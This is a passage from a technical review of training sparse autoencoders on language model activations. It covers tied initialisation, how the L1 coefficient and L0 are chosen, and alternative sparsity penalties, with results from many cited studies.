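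Gao and colleagues separately tested starting with tied weights, using TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 small. It substantially reduced reconstruction error in dictionaries with about 128,000 latents. With two million latents, tied initialization and an extra loss term that trains dead latents together accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. These autoencoders had no L1 penalty, but the argument about the first training steps applies at least as strongly with one.

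Initialising the encoder as the decoder's transpose needs some care in very wide dictionaries, because the initial reconstruction can be much larger than the input. If the decoder columns are random vectors of length c, the encoder rows equal them and there are no biases, about half of the latents fire on any input and the reconstruction is roughly c²m/(2n) times the input. For n = 512 and c = 0.1, this factor is 0.04 with m = 4,096 latents but about 10 with a million. Anthropic observed that the initial reconstruction loss rises with the number of latents, and listed the initialisation among the parts of the recipe that likely needed improvement.

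Tied initialisation may also make results more reproducible. Jedryszek and Crook trained L1 autoencoders with 1,568 latents on images of handwritten digits, using three random seeds. With separately initialised matrices, only 4% of latents had a counterpart in another run whose decoder column had a cosine above 0.7. With tied initialisation and unit-length columns, 48% did, though the unit-length columns may explain part of the increase. Under a stricter test that also required the encoder rows to match, the share was below 2% in both versions, so latents with similar decoder columns can have quite different encoder rows.

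*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) still uses this compromise. The encoder was drawn at random, and the decoder started as its transpose, with columns rescaled to unit length. No run had more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint, although training also used an extra loss term for dead latents.

### How far apart do the two directions end up?

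The similarity between encoder rows and decoder columns varies widely between collections of autoencoders. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found an average cosine of about 0.8 in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama Scope, a collection for Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were well below the Gemma values at every depth.

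The difference between the encoder and decoder directions can carry information about the model. Liu and Deng compared the encoder rows for Llama with the vectors that represent input tokens, and the decoder columns with the vectors that determine output tokens. In early layers, many rows matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost no columns matched a coherent group of output tokens. In the final layer, more than half of the columns matched a coherent group of output tokens, but hardly any rows matched input tokens. If the encoder were the transpose of the decoder, both comparisons would have to use the same direction for each feature.

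*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls the mismatch natural and benign, since the row determines when a latent fires and the column determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Brzozowski and Chung treat poor alignment as a sign of a useless latent, but the two views are compatible because they measure alignment by the dot product of row and column instead of the cosine, so the row's length also matters. In the worked geometry, each untied row has a cosine of 0.6 with its column but a dot product of exactly 1.

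In the autoencoders that Brzozowski and Chung examined, the latents formed two groups, one well aligned and one with dot products near 0. In ReLU autoencoders for an MLP layer of a Pythia model, latents with higher dot products were more likely to reappear in a larger dictionary (a correlation of 0.65) and tended to have somewhat higher automated interpretability scores (a correlation of 0.32). A latent with a dot product near 0 barely responds to the direction it writes, which is hard to reconcile with the latent detecting a feature.

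Their remedy is a weaker constraint than tying. It fixes every dot product at 1 but leaves the row free in all directions perpendicular to its column:

```
w_i = d_i / ‖d_i‖² + (any vector perpendicular to d_i)
```

The rows (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) both satisfy this constraint, so the encoder can still separate similar features. Brzozowski and Chung tested it with the length-weighted L1 penalty on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. In dictionaries of about 4,000 latents, the share of dead latents fell from roughly 20% to almost none, and the reconstructions preserved more of the model's performance at the same L0. Independent training runs also produced more similar dictionaries.

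In a test of removing an unwanted concept, such as gender from a classifier of professions, the constrained version did better throughout on Pythia. On Gemma, standard training did slightly better when L0 was about 110 or less. The constraint also still allows absorption. The general latent's encoder row g_1 − g_2 and decoder column g_1 have a dot product of exactly 1, so the encoder can still switch that latent off for "short".

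## How is the L1 coefficient chosen?

Several of the comparisons above, including the last one on Gemma, came out differently at different values of L0. In a standard autoencoder, researchers control L0 only indirectly, by choosing λ. After training, they measure how many latents are active.

### Why the loss cannot choose λ

For most training settings, one can try several values and keep the one with the lowest loss. This fails for λ because λ is part of the loss. Write E for the average squared error and S for the average L1 norm. The lowest loss available at a given λ is

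```
L*(λ) = minimum over all autoencoders of (E + λS)
```

Minimizing the training loss is not a useful way to choose λ, because raising λ never lowers the loss of a given autoencoder. The minimum possible loss is therefore lowest at λ = 0, where a wide autoencoder can copy its input. Anthropic notes that losses at different λ are not comparable, and the team chose the values that gave the most useful latents for later analysis. Once λ is fixed, the loss can guide the other choices. With λ at 5, the team used the loss to decide how to divide a computing budget between more latents and more training steps.

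The same expression gives λ a meaning. Suppose that the best autoencoder at λ_1 has error E_1 and L1 norm S_1, and the best one at a larger λ_2 has E_2 and S_2. Neither can have a lower loss than the other at the other's λ, which implies

```
λ_1  ≤  (E_2 − E_1) / (S_1 − S_2)  ≤  λ_2
```

λ is the increase in squared error that training will accept to reduce the total activation (the L1 norm) by one unit. A higher λ gives a higher error and a lower L1 norm, at least when training finds the optimum. L0 usually falls too, but this isn't guaranteed.

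### Tracing the frontier

Researchers can't use the loss to choose λ, so they train one autoencoder for each of several values of λ and compare sparsity and reconstruction. They discard any run that has both a higher L0 and a worse reconstruction than another, and the remaining runs form the sparsity–reconstruction frontier. Bricken and colleagues plotted a version of this comparison with one line for each λ and a point on the line for each dictionary size.

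The frontier cannot be used to choose among the remaining runs, because each has the best reconstruction at its own L0. Changing λ moves the autoencoder along the frontier without improving it. For example, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) fine-tunes a trained autoencoder with a more flexible activation function, and reports that with an L1 penalty, no coefficient improved on the original autoencoder's frontier.

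A single score combining sparsity and accuracy would settle the choice of λ. Bricken and colleagues tried one, a measure of total information, and dropped it. It could favour runs with hundreds of active latents over much sparser ones when the reconstruction error was low, so it would have led them to choose a small λ. They went back to inspecting latents, and describe their methods for choosing settings like λ as far from perfect.

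### What a published value means

Published values of λ range from 0.00004, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues used on Gemma, to 5, Anthropic's default. Most of this range does not necessarily reflect differences in sparsity, because the value depends on how the loss is written in the code and on the units of the activation vectors.

Averaging the squared error over the n coordinates instead of summing it, as mentioned earlier, makes λ do the work of nλ, because E/n + λS is just E + nλS divided by n. The units matter too. Multiplying every input by s multiplies the activations by s, the L1 norm by s and the squared error by s². The loss becomes s²E + λsS, and only a coefficient of sλ keeps the two terms in their old proportion. The soft threshold derived earlier, λ/2, gives the same answer, since a threshold must grow with the quantity it applies to. (A penalty that counts active latents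 does not grow with the inputs at all, so its coefficient would need a factor of s².)

Starting from λ = 2 with a summed error, n = 512 and m = 4,096, these coefficients all produce the same autoencoder, apart from the units of its activations:

| Convention | Factor | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error summed over coordinates | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error averaged over coordinates | 1/n | 0.0039 |
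| Squared error summed, then halved | 1/2 | 1 |
| Inputs multiplied by 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Penalty divided by the number of latents | m | 8,192 |

Confusing a summed error with an averaged one can ruin a replication. Bricken and colleagues averaged the error, but their printed formula sums it. Anyone who copied a coefficient of 0.004 into that formula would get a soft threshold of 0.002 instead of about 1, and the penalty would have almost no effect.

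Cunningham and colleagues also write the error as a sum, and give a coefficient of 0.00086 for the dictionaries in their interpretability comparison. Wright and Sharkey's coefficient of 0.002, used with an averaged error, is equivalent to 1.02 with a summed error. If Cunningham and colleagues did sum the error, their penalty was about 1,200 times weaker. If their code instead averaged it over 512 coordinates, their coefficient would be equivalent to 0.44, and their penalty would be weaker by a factor of only about two. The printed formula and coefficient do not rule out either possibility.

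### Putting the inputs on a common scale

Even within one model, such as GPT-2 small, the average length of residual stream vectors changes from layer to layer. If one layer's vectors are ten times as long as another's, the same λ is in effect ten times weaker there. Using one λ for every layer can therefore give some autoencoders an L0 in the tens and others an L0 in the hundreds.

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe multiplies the whole dataset by one constant, chosen so that the vectors have an average length of √n, where n is their dimension. The aim was for a given λ to mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes. A length of √n suits this aim because a vector of that length has a root-mean-square dot product of about 1 with a random unit direction, whatever n is. The default λ of 5 corresponds to a soft threshold of 2.5, so a lone latent stays off unless its direction's dot product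 with the input is at least 2.5 times the typical size for a random direction.

One constant cannot correct for every difference between layers. Two layers with vectors of the same average length may hold different numbers of features, or features of different strengths. Anthropic's results show how much variation remains. Each run below had 131,072 latents and 200,000 training steps. The error column gives the normalised squared error.

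| Activation vectors | λ | L0 | L1 norm | Error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 17.2 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 38.7 | 11.6 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 10 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 95.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 5 | 69.9 | 56.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 10 | 26.5 | 39.4 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
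| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

At λ = 2, the MLP layer of the four-layer model has more than three times as many active latents as its residual stream. The default λ of 5 gives an L0 ranging from 33 to 70. So scaling the inputs makes a given value of λ a reasonable starting point for a new model, but one still has to try several values.

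Sparsity also becomes more expensive as L0 falls. In the residual stream, going from λ = 2 to λ = 5 switches off 48 latents per input and costs 5.3 percentage points of loss recovered, or 0.11 points for each latent. Going from 5 to 10 switches off another 25 and costs 6.6 points, or 0.27 for each. In the four-layer model's MLP the cost rises from 0.02 to 0.10 points. (As noted earlier, such percentages are only comparable within one site.)

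The table can also be used to check whether the squared error is summed or averaged over the input's dimensions. The recipe's formula sums it, but another post in the same update writes the loss as "MSE + 5L1", which suggests an average. Suppose that the one-layer model has 512 MLP neurons, as in 2023, and that the normalised error is a fraction of the inputs' squared length, which is about n after scaling. Between λ = 2 and λ = 5, the summed error rises by 0.0356 × 512 = 18.2 while the L1 norm falls by 5.6, a ratio of 3.2. If each autoencoder minimises its own loss, this ratio should lie between the two coefficients, and it does. Between λ = 5 and λ = 10 the ratio is 7.5, which is also in range. With an averaged error the ratios would be 0.006 and 0.015, far below the coefficients, so the numbers fit the summed formula.

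### Warm-up and unstable L0

Anthropic raises λ linearly from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training, which is 10,000 steps in a run of 200,000. This gives latents time to learn useful directions before the penalty can switch them off. In *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) raised λ over the first third of training. Their L1 autoencoders had no problem with dead latents as long as training included this warm-up.

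The L0 values in the table also need some caution. Anthropic found cases where training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. Very weak activations can explain this. Suppose an input activates 20 latents with strength 1 and another 10 with strength 0.01. Switching off the weak ten lowers the L1 norm from 20.1 to 20, a change of 0.5%, and hardly affects the reconstruction, but L0 falls from 30 to 20. The loss is nearly the same for both codes, so small differences in training can determine which one the autoencoder learns. A 30% gap in L0 between two points on a frontier may therefore mean very little. For this reason, Anthropic preferred to judge changes to its training recipe by comparing the loss of runs with the same λ, at several values of λ.

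Anyone who wants a particular L0 has to search for the λ that produces it, and the relation between the two is non-linear and differs from model to model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso automate the search with a controller that adjusts λ during training. After the warm-up, the controller compares a running average of L0 with the target after every batch. It raises λ if L0 is too high and lowers λ if L0 is too low, by at most 0.03% per batch. When L0 is already moving towards the target, the adjustments become a hundred times smaller to keep L0 from overshooting. At the full rate, changing λ tenfold takes about 7,700 of the roughly 195,000 batches in a run. The researcher no longer has to choose λ, but still has to choose the target L0.

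### Does a correct L0 exist?

The frontier curves of Cunningham and colleagues had no bend. One might expect a bend at the typical number of active features in a layer, if there is such a number, because extra latents above it would only fit small details, while each latent removed below it would lose a whole feature. Most later work has treated the choice among reasonably low L0 values as a matter of preference.

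*Sparse but Wrong*, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, argues that this is a mistake, and that an autoencoder with the wrong L0 learns the wrong directions. In their smallest experiment, five features with perpendicular directions were each present in 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. They used BatchTopK autoencoders, in which L0 is set directly. With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five directions. With an L0 of 1.8, it drifted away from the correct solution even though training started there. The latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first feature's direction. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, this component was negative. When the features were uncorrelated, no mixing occurred.

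A larger version had 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. When the autoencoder's L0 was also 11, it learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but at an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

The autoencoder learns wrong directions because they give a lower squared error when too few latents fire. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while one built by hand from the true directions and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. This is the feature hedging described earlier, caused here by too few active latents instead of too few latents overall. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove, for a simplified autoencoder and perpendicular features, that the correct directions are not a local minimum of the error when some inputs contain more features than there are latents allowed to fire.

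These results weaken the argument that there is no correct L0. When L0 is below the true value, mixing features gives a lower error than a correct dictionary could, which would smooth out any bend in the frontier. The results also suggest that the frontier is a poor way to judge autoencoders, since someone comparing reconstructions at an L0 of 5 would have rejected the true dictionary.

### Looking for it in language models

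A language model's true L0 is unknown, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes an indirect sign. If many latents contain a bit of the same features, their decoder columns should resemble each other more. The measure is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of columns:

```
c_dec = average over pairs i < j of |cos(d_i, d_j)|
```

In the 50-feature experiment, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0. On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, but on layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range at higher L0. In both models, c_dec rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can classify text, peaked at about the same L0. Most of the public autoencoders the two researchers surveyed had an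 L0 below 100.

The agreement with probing is the best evidence that c_dec measures something useful, but c_dec can't identify a single correct L0. Its inventors recommend it mainly for ruling out an L0 that is too low. It also relies on the true directions being nearly perpendicular. If related features in a language model have similar directions, the correct dictionary would not necessarily have the lowest c_dec. A single L0 may also not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma, the pattern of matches between columns and inputs suggested that some latents had become purer while others had begun to mix features.

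An L0 of 200 is also too high for the coherence theorem to guarantee that the sparsest code is unique. For Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors, which have length 2,304, and an ideal dictionary of 32,768 directions, the guarantee holds only up to 25 active latents. The rough average-case formula for random dictionaries allows about 430.

### Does the argument apply to L1 autoencoders?

*Sparse but Wrong* tested BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders but none with an L1 penalty. The difference matters because the paper's proof assumes a hard limit on the number of active latents, whereas an L1 autoencoder can activate another latent if the reduction in error outweighs the added L1 penalty.

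However, the L1 penalty creates a similar pressure through shrinkage. Suppose that an L1 autoencoder has the correct, perpendicular directions and a latent for every feature. Whenever feature j is present, its latent falls short, so the reconstruction is missing a little of d_j. If latent i tends to be active at the same time, tilting column d_i towards d_j would make up part of the shortfall. With the decoder bias at its best value, the strength of this pull is

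```
λ / (1 − p_j) × Cov(f_i, presence of feature j)
```

where p_j is the share of inputs containing feature j, and Cov is the covariance. The pull is positive for features that occur together, negative for features that avoid each other, and zero for independent ones, the same pattern as in the five-feature experiment. But it is there at every λ above zero and grows in proportion to λ. On this simplified account, no value of λ makes the directions exactly right when features are correlated. A small λ reduces the pull, but it also weakens the pressure for a sparse code, and Conjecture's toy experiments found that recovery failed when λ was too low. The best λ would then be a compromise.

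The direction in which L0 changes during training may also matter. In the 50-feature experiment, autoencoders whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features, while those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. Warming λ up from zero lowers L0 to its final value, which is the safer direction if the result carries over to L1.

*SynthSAEBench* includes L1 autoencoders. Its artificial data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 features active on average. Some features are correlated, and some are arranged in hierarchies. The autoencoders had 4,096 latents and an L0 between 15 and 45. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but fire more often when those features were absent. No design came close to a perfect score at any L0, and the best reached an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear classifiers trained with the correct labels.

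These autoencoders had far fewer latents than there were features, so 34 was not necessarily the right target. *Sparse but Wrong* tested 25 latents on data with 50 features. On average, 11 features were active at once, 7.6 of them among the 25 most common. The latents were purest at an L0 near 7.6 rather than 11, though they still contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own. A suitable L0 therefore depends on the dictionary size as well as the model, and a λ tuned for one width may be wrong for another.

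## Would another penalty on the same ReLU autoencoder work better?

The L1 penalty pushes all activations down equally hard, and tuning λ only changes how hard. Several researchers have therefore kept the ReLU encoder and linear decoder but replaced L1 with a penalty that rises near zero and flattens out for large activations. This should still switch off weakly matching latents while leaving strong activations almost unshrunk.

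### Penalties that flatten

If each activation f adds λg(f) to the loss, the penalty pushes it down with a force of λ times the slope of g. These are the main candidates:

```
L1                     g = f                      slope 1
square root            g = √f                     slope 1 / (2√f)
Lp, with 0 < p < 1     g = f^p                    slope p f^(p−1)
tanh                   g = (A/B) tanh(Bf)         slope A / cosh²(Bf)
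ratio                  g = f / (f + ε)            slope ε / (f + ε)²
```

In the tanh penalty, A is the slope at zero and 1/B is roughly the activation at which the curve flattens. A tiny B gives L1 again, and a huge B with A/B held fixed gives the count. The slopes differ most for very weak and very strong activations:

| Penalty | f = 0.01 | f = 0.1 | f = 1 | f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
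| Square root | 5 | 1.58 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Lp, p = 0.2 | 7.96 | 1.26 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| tanh, A = B = 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.42 | below 0.00000001 |
| Ratio, ε = 0.2 | 4.54 | 2.22 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

In the one-latent problem with λ = 0.4, a match of 2 gives an activation of 1.8 under L1, 1.93 under the square root and 1.99 under tanh. A match of 0.5 gives 0.3, 0 and 0.32, in the same order. Under the square root, the latent stays off until the match reaches about 0.51, where the best activation jumps from 0 to 0.34. The square root is therefore closer to the count penalty, which also has a jump, than to soft thresholding, where the activation rises continuously from 0.

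Rescaling the activation vectors affects the penalties differently. Multiplying all activations by ten multiplies f^p by a constant, so changing λ can compensate. The tanh and ratio penalties have a built-in scale, set by B or ε, and a value that suits one layer may be far too small or too large for another.

The review *Representation Learning* (2012) traces the flattening penalty log(1 + f²) to Olshausen and Field's 1996 sparse coding work, and notes that few sparse autoencoder papers had used L1. The log penalty has zero slope at f = 0, so it does not by itself turn weak activations into exact zeros.

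### Weak activations and the square root

Weak activations are often hard to interpret, which is one reason to penalize them more heavily. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, studied autoencoders with four latents per dimension on the layer 3 residual stream of Pythia-70M. One latent's strong activations fell mostly on apostrophes, but its weak ones fell on many unrelated tokens. When about 20 latents fired on a token, the strongest five or so tended to make sense, and the rest made less sense the weaker they were.

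They first tried simply deleting the weak activations of a trained L1 autoencoder. They compared four rules:

- Remove a fixed number of the weakest activations on each input.
- Remove activations below some percentage of that latent's maximum.
- Remove the lowest percentiles of each latent's activations.
- Remove everything below one threshold shared by all latents.

The shared threshold worked best. It could halve L0 while raising the language model's prediction loss by only about 0.08. Deleting the weak activations raised both the squared error and the prediction loss, so at least some of them carry information that the model uses, even if they look obscure. If they had only fitted noise irrelevant to the model's predictions, deleting them would have raised only the squared error.

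Lucia Quirke then trained autoencoders with the square-root penalty. They predicted better than L1 autoencoders at the same L0, except below an L0 of about 15, where they did worse. The reconstructions' lengths improved most, as expected from less shrinkage, but their directions improved too. The median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43.

With equal coefficients, the square-root penalty becomes gentler than L1 at an activation of 0.25, where their slopes cross, just below the L1 median. The post puts this point at 1, where √f equals f, but training responds to the penalties' slopes rather than their values. The post also suggests trying √(0.1f) to spare activations of around 0.1. This only multiplies λ by 0.32, so it would not change the relative penalty on different activations.

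Taking the square root twice, which gives p = 0.25, produced worse results than taking it once. The square-root autoencoders also had more latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, and earlier work had found such latents mostly uninterpretable. This count is rough because it came from only 100,000 tokens. Riggs and Brinkmann report no systematic test of interpretability, so their experiment supports the square root as a way to improve reconstruction but provides little evidence about whether the latents are interpretable.

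### A better frontier with worse latents

Anthropic ran into this problem with the tanh penalty in February 2024. The team had come to believe that shrinkage was part of the reason their autoencoders recovered a low share of the MLP's loss. Replacing L1 with tanh gave better results on L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but the latents were much harder to interpret.

The team traced the difficulty to latents that fired too often. There were many more of these than under L1, and the most frequent fired on over 10% of tokens. Such a latent might track something common, such as position in the text, but it might also mix many unrelated features. Varying A and B over a wide range did not fix the problem, and neither did several small changes to the architecture.

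They considered the theory that L1 works partly because it penalises strong activations. In its simplest form, the theory concerns the total push a latent receives from the penalty. A latent with an activation of 5 on a fifth of all tokens gets the full slope λ from L1 on each of those tokens, but almost nothing from tanh with A = B = 1, so the tanh penalty doesn't discourage it from firing so often. If this were the explanation, a sufficiently strong tanh penalty would remove the frequent latents, but the team did not see that happen. They set the method aside without an explanation.

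Anthropic asked readers to treat the result as preliminary, but it is still the clearest warning in this literature against judging a penalty by the sparsity–reconstruction frontier. An autoencoder can activate fewer latents per token on average and preserve more of the model's performance, yet be harder for a person to interpret. Something similar may have happened at Google DeepMind. Rajamanoharan recalled in an online discussion that a modified penalty had reduced shrinkage in standard autoencoders and raised loss recovered at low L0, but his team moved on to Gated SAEs without checking interpretability.

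### Starting with L1 and lowering p

A penalty that rises very steeply near zero can also turn off a latent that should be active, as the one-latent problem shows. With a match of 2 and λ = 0.4, training under L1 pushes any activation below 1.8 upwards, because the squared error falls faster than the penalty rises. Under the square root, the penalty's slope grows without limit near zero, so training pushes an activation below about 0.0025 to zero, although the best value is 1.93. With p = 0.2, this happens below about 0.0075. The range is also wider for weaker matches, reaching 0.03 under the square root for a match of 0.6.

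An off latent is therefore a local minimum even when its direction would be useful. L1 does not make the whole problem safe, since *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) analyses spurious minima in a framework that covers ReLU autoencoders along with newer designs. But a steep penalty adds traps of its own. (The tanh penalty does not have this particular one, because its slope at zero is only A. With λ = 0.4 and A = B = 1, the one-latent loss has a single minimum.)

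In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used p-annealing, which penalises the sum of f^p and gradually lowers p during training. In early experiments with a low p from the start, they had seen training get stuck in local optima. To avoid this, they started with p = 1, which is L1, so that most latents should already have found a useful direction by the time p falls. In their runs, p stayed at 1 for the first 10,000 of about 36,600 training steps and then fell linearly to 0.2.

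The coefficient has to change along with p. Ten activations of 0.1 have an L1 norm of 1, but at p = 0.2 their penalty is 6.3. A coefficient that suited the end of training would be far too weak at the beginning, and the group found that keeping it constant was worse than using a constant p. They therefore rescaled λ at each step by the ratio of the old penalty to the new one on recent batches:

```
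new λ = old λ × (sum of f^p_old) / (sum of f^p_new)
```

To test the method on features they could check, they used two small transformers, one trained on lists of moves from chess games and the other on lists of moves from Othello games. Both models saw only the moves, but earlier work had shown that linear probes could read the position of the pieces from their activations. Statements like "there is a knight on f3" could therefore serve as candidate features, since their truth is known for every position. There were 768 of these for chess and 128 for Othello. For each game, they trained over 500 autoencoders with 4,096 or 8,192 latents on the residual stream after layer 6.

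They scored the autoencoders in two ways. For **coverage**, they took the F1 score of the latent that best detects each board property and averaged these scores over the properties. A latent counted as "on" when its activation was above some fraction of its maximum. For **board reconstruction**, they used 1,000 games to find latents that were right about some property at least 95% of the time. They then used only those latents to rebuild the positions in another 1,000 games, and calculated the F1 score for each board.

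| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoder, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are the best scores across all training methods, so they show how hard the test is, not how much p-annealing helps. Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents detect a combination of pieces. When such a latent fires, all of those pieces are reliably present, but it is a poor detector for any one of them. The low scores on the random model are reassuring, given the finding that automated descriptions often fail to distinguish trained language models from random ones.

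In plots for the separate methods, p-annealing gave consistently better coverage and a better frontier than constant L1, and it reduced shrinkage about as much as Gated SAEs did. Its coverage was also comparable to that of Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation, although Gated SAEs recovered more loss on chess. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents had better board-game scores than those with 4,096, even though the two sizes looked the same on L0 and loss recovered.

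Board games are a narrow test, and researchers chose the properties to look for. *CE-Bench* (2025) offers broadly encouraging evidence from a language model. It scored 36 autoencoders of six designs, each with about 65,000 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. P-annealing and TopK had the highest predicted interpretability. The prediction takes sparsity into account, so it doesn't measure only how well a person understands the latents.

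The gain from p-annealing, which changes the penalty's shape during training, evidently does not extend to reproducibility. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, trained autoencoders on the same layer from different random starts and measured how similar the resulting dictionaries were, with 1 for a perfect match. Standard L1 scored 0.572 and p-annealing 0.573, while Gated SAEs scored 0.703.

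### Approximating the count on GPT-2 small

The ratio penalty f/(f + ε) is another smooth approximation to L0. It is 0 at f = 0 and approaches 1 for strong activations, so its sum over latents is roughly the number of active latents. *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* tried it on an early layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream, with 24,576 latents and ε = 0.2.

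The loss had a third term to keep latents from dying. If s_i is the share of tokens on which latent i fires, the term adds

```
ReLU(log10(0.00001) − log10(s_i))
```

for each latent, multiplied by a small coefficient. It is zero for any latent that fires on at least one token in 100,000, 1 for one that fires on one in a million, and 2 for one in ten million. A single batch is too small to measure such rare events, so the method averages s_i over many recent steps.

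The comparison was a published L1 autoencoder of the same size, trained with ghost grads:

| Sparsity term | L0 | Squared error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 reference | 14.60 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
| Ratio, λ = 0.00003 | 19.34 | 0.00070 | 79 |
| Ratio, λ = 0.00005 | 13.76 | 0.00078 | 94 |
| Ratio, λ = 0.00009 | 9.27 | 0.00093 | 218 |

The last two runs were sparser and had lower error than the reference. Their loss replaced L1 with the ratio penalty and added the frequency term, and the discussion below the post gives results for each change separately. With the ratio penalty alone, at least half the latents died and the error was several times higher, much as with L1 alone. With L1 plus the frequency term, the error was about as low as in the new runs, but L0 was roughly twice as high. The frequency term therefore kept latents from dying, and the ratio penalty made the code sparser.

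Very frequent latents appeared here too. In the run examined, nine latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, and one of those fired on 99%. Several tracked simple features such as the position in the text or the distance from the last comma, but at least one had no clear meaning. Oddly, tanh did not produce such latents in this set-up, although it gave a worse frontier than the ratio. Frequent latents are therefore a recurring risk with flattening penalties, but no single formula always produces them.

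One can penalise high frequency directly by reversing the third term so that it applies to latents above some maximum frequency. The post reports that this worked to some extent but did not work better than the main loss. It is also unclear which frequent latents should be removed, because a latent for position in the text may be both common and real.

### Penalties from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic returned to the tanh penalty in its January 2025 recipe, with B = 4, but replaced the plain ReLU with JumpReLU, which has a learned threshold. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) still uses the tanh penalty with JumpReLU for transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

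A different approach keeps the constant slope of L1 but gives each latent its own coefficient. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes an adaptive elastic net, which combines L1 with a squared penalty. During training, the weight on latent i's L1 term is proportional to

```
(h_ref / h_i)^γ
```

where h_i is the latent's average activity and h_ref is the average for the most active latents. With γ = 1, a latent a tenth as active as the reference gets ten times the penalty, up to a fixed maximum that keeps nearly dead latents from receiving an unlimited one. Because only the ratio counts, the weights do not depend on the scale of the layer.

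This removes much of the shrinkage in strongly active latents and makes it harder for interference to switch on a latent that is usually off. The paper proves stability and consistency results for an idealised version. But if the average includes tokens on which a latent is off, the latent can have a high average because it fires strongly or because it fires often. The weighting would then give the smallest penalty to the latents that caused problems under tanh.

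*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) instead uses a penalty that measures how unevenly each latent's activations are spread over a batch. With n inputs, and leaving out a learned offset, it is

```
(L1 norm / L2 norm − 1) / (√n − 1)
```

where both norms run over the latent's n activations, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a batch has 10,000 inputs. A latent that fires equally strongly on 100 of them scores 0.09, and one that fires on 2,500 scores 0.49. Multiplying the activations by ten changes neither score. The penalty thus has no incentive to shrink a latent's activations as a whole and directly discourages frequent firing, the two properties that L1 and tanh each lack in part. However, its latents are quadratic functions of the input, so the result does not show how the penalty would work in a ReLU autoencoder.

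### Is the push on strong activations useful after all?

Anthropic's unexplained result left open whether L1's pressure on strong activations does more than shrink them, and Rajamanoharan suspected that it does. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also reported that JumpReLU autoencoders trained with a penalty on the number of active latents have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. He guessed, without checking, that an L1 penalty would remove these latents but worsen the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

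*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides a more direct test, but of reproducibility rather than frequency. It measures how many of the 50 most important latents reappear when an autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. With ReLU and L1, 95% to 100% of them reappeared in every model tested. Several designs without an L1 penalty reproduced these latents much less reliably than the rest of the dictionary, at least in models where a single direction accounts for 93% or more of the variance in the activation vectors.

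Gated SAEs make a good test case because their sparsity penalty does not reach the parameters used only for activation strengths. On GPT-2, only 11% of the top 50 latents reappeared, but adding a penalty on the strengths raised this to 98%. Unexplained variance fell slightly, from 0.157 to 0.146, while L0 rose from 56.8 to 59.9. The pressure on the strengths themselves was responsible for the increase in reappearing latents, since a weaker version of the penalty gave 89% when it acted only on the parameters for the strengths and 10% when it acted only through the shared encoder.

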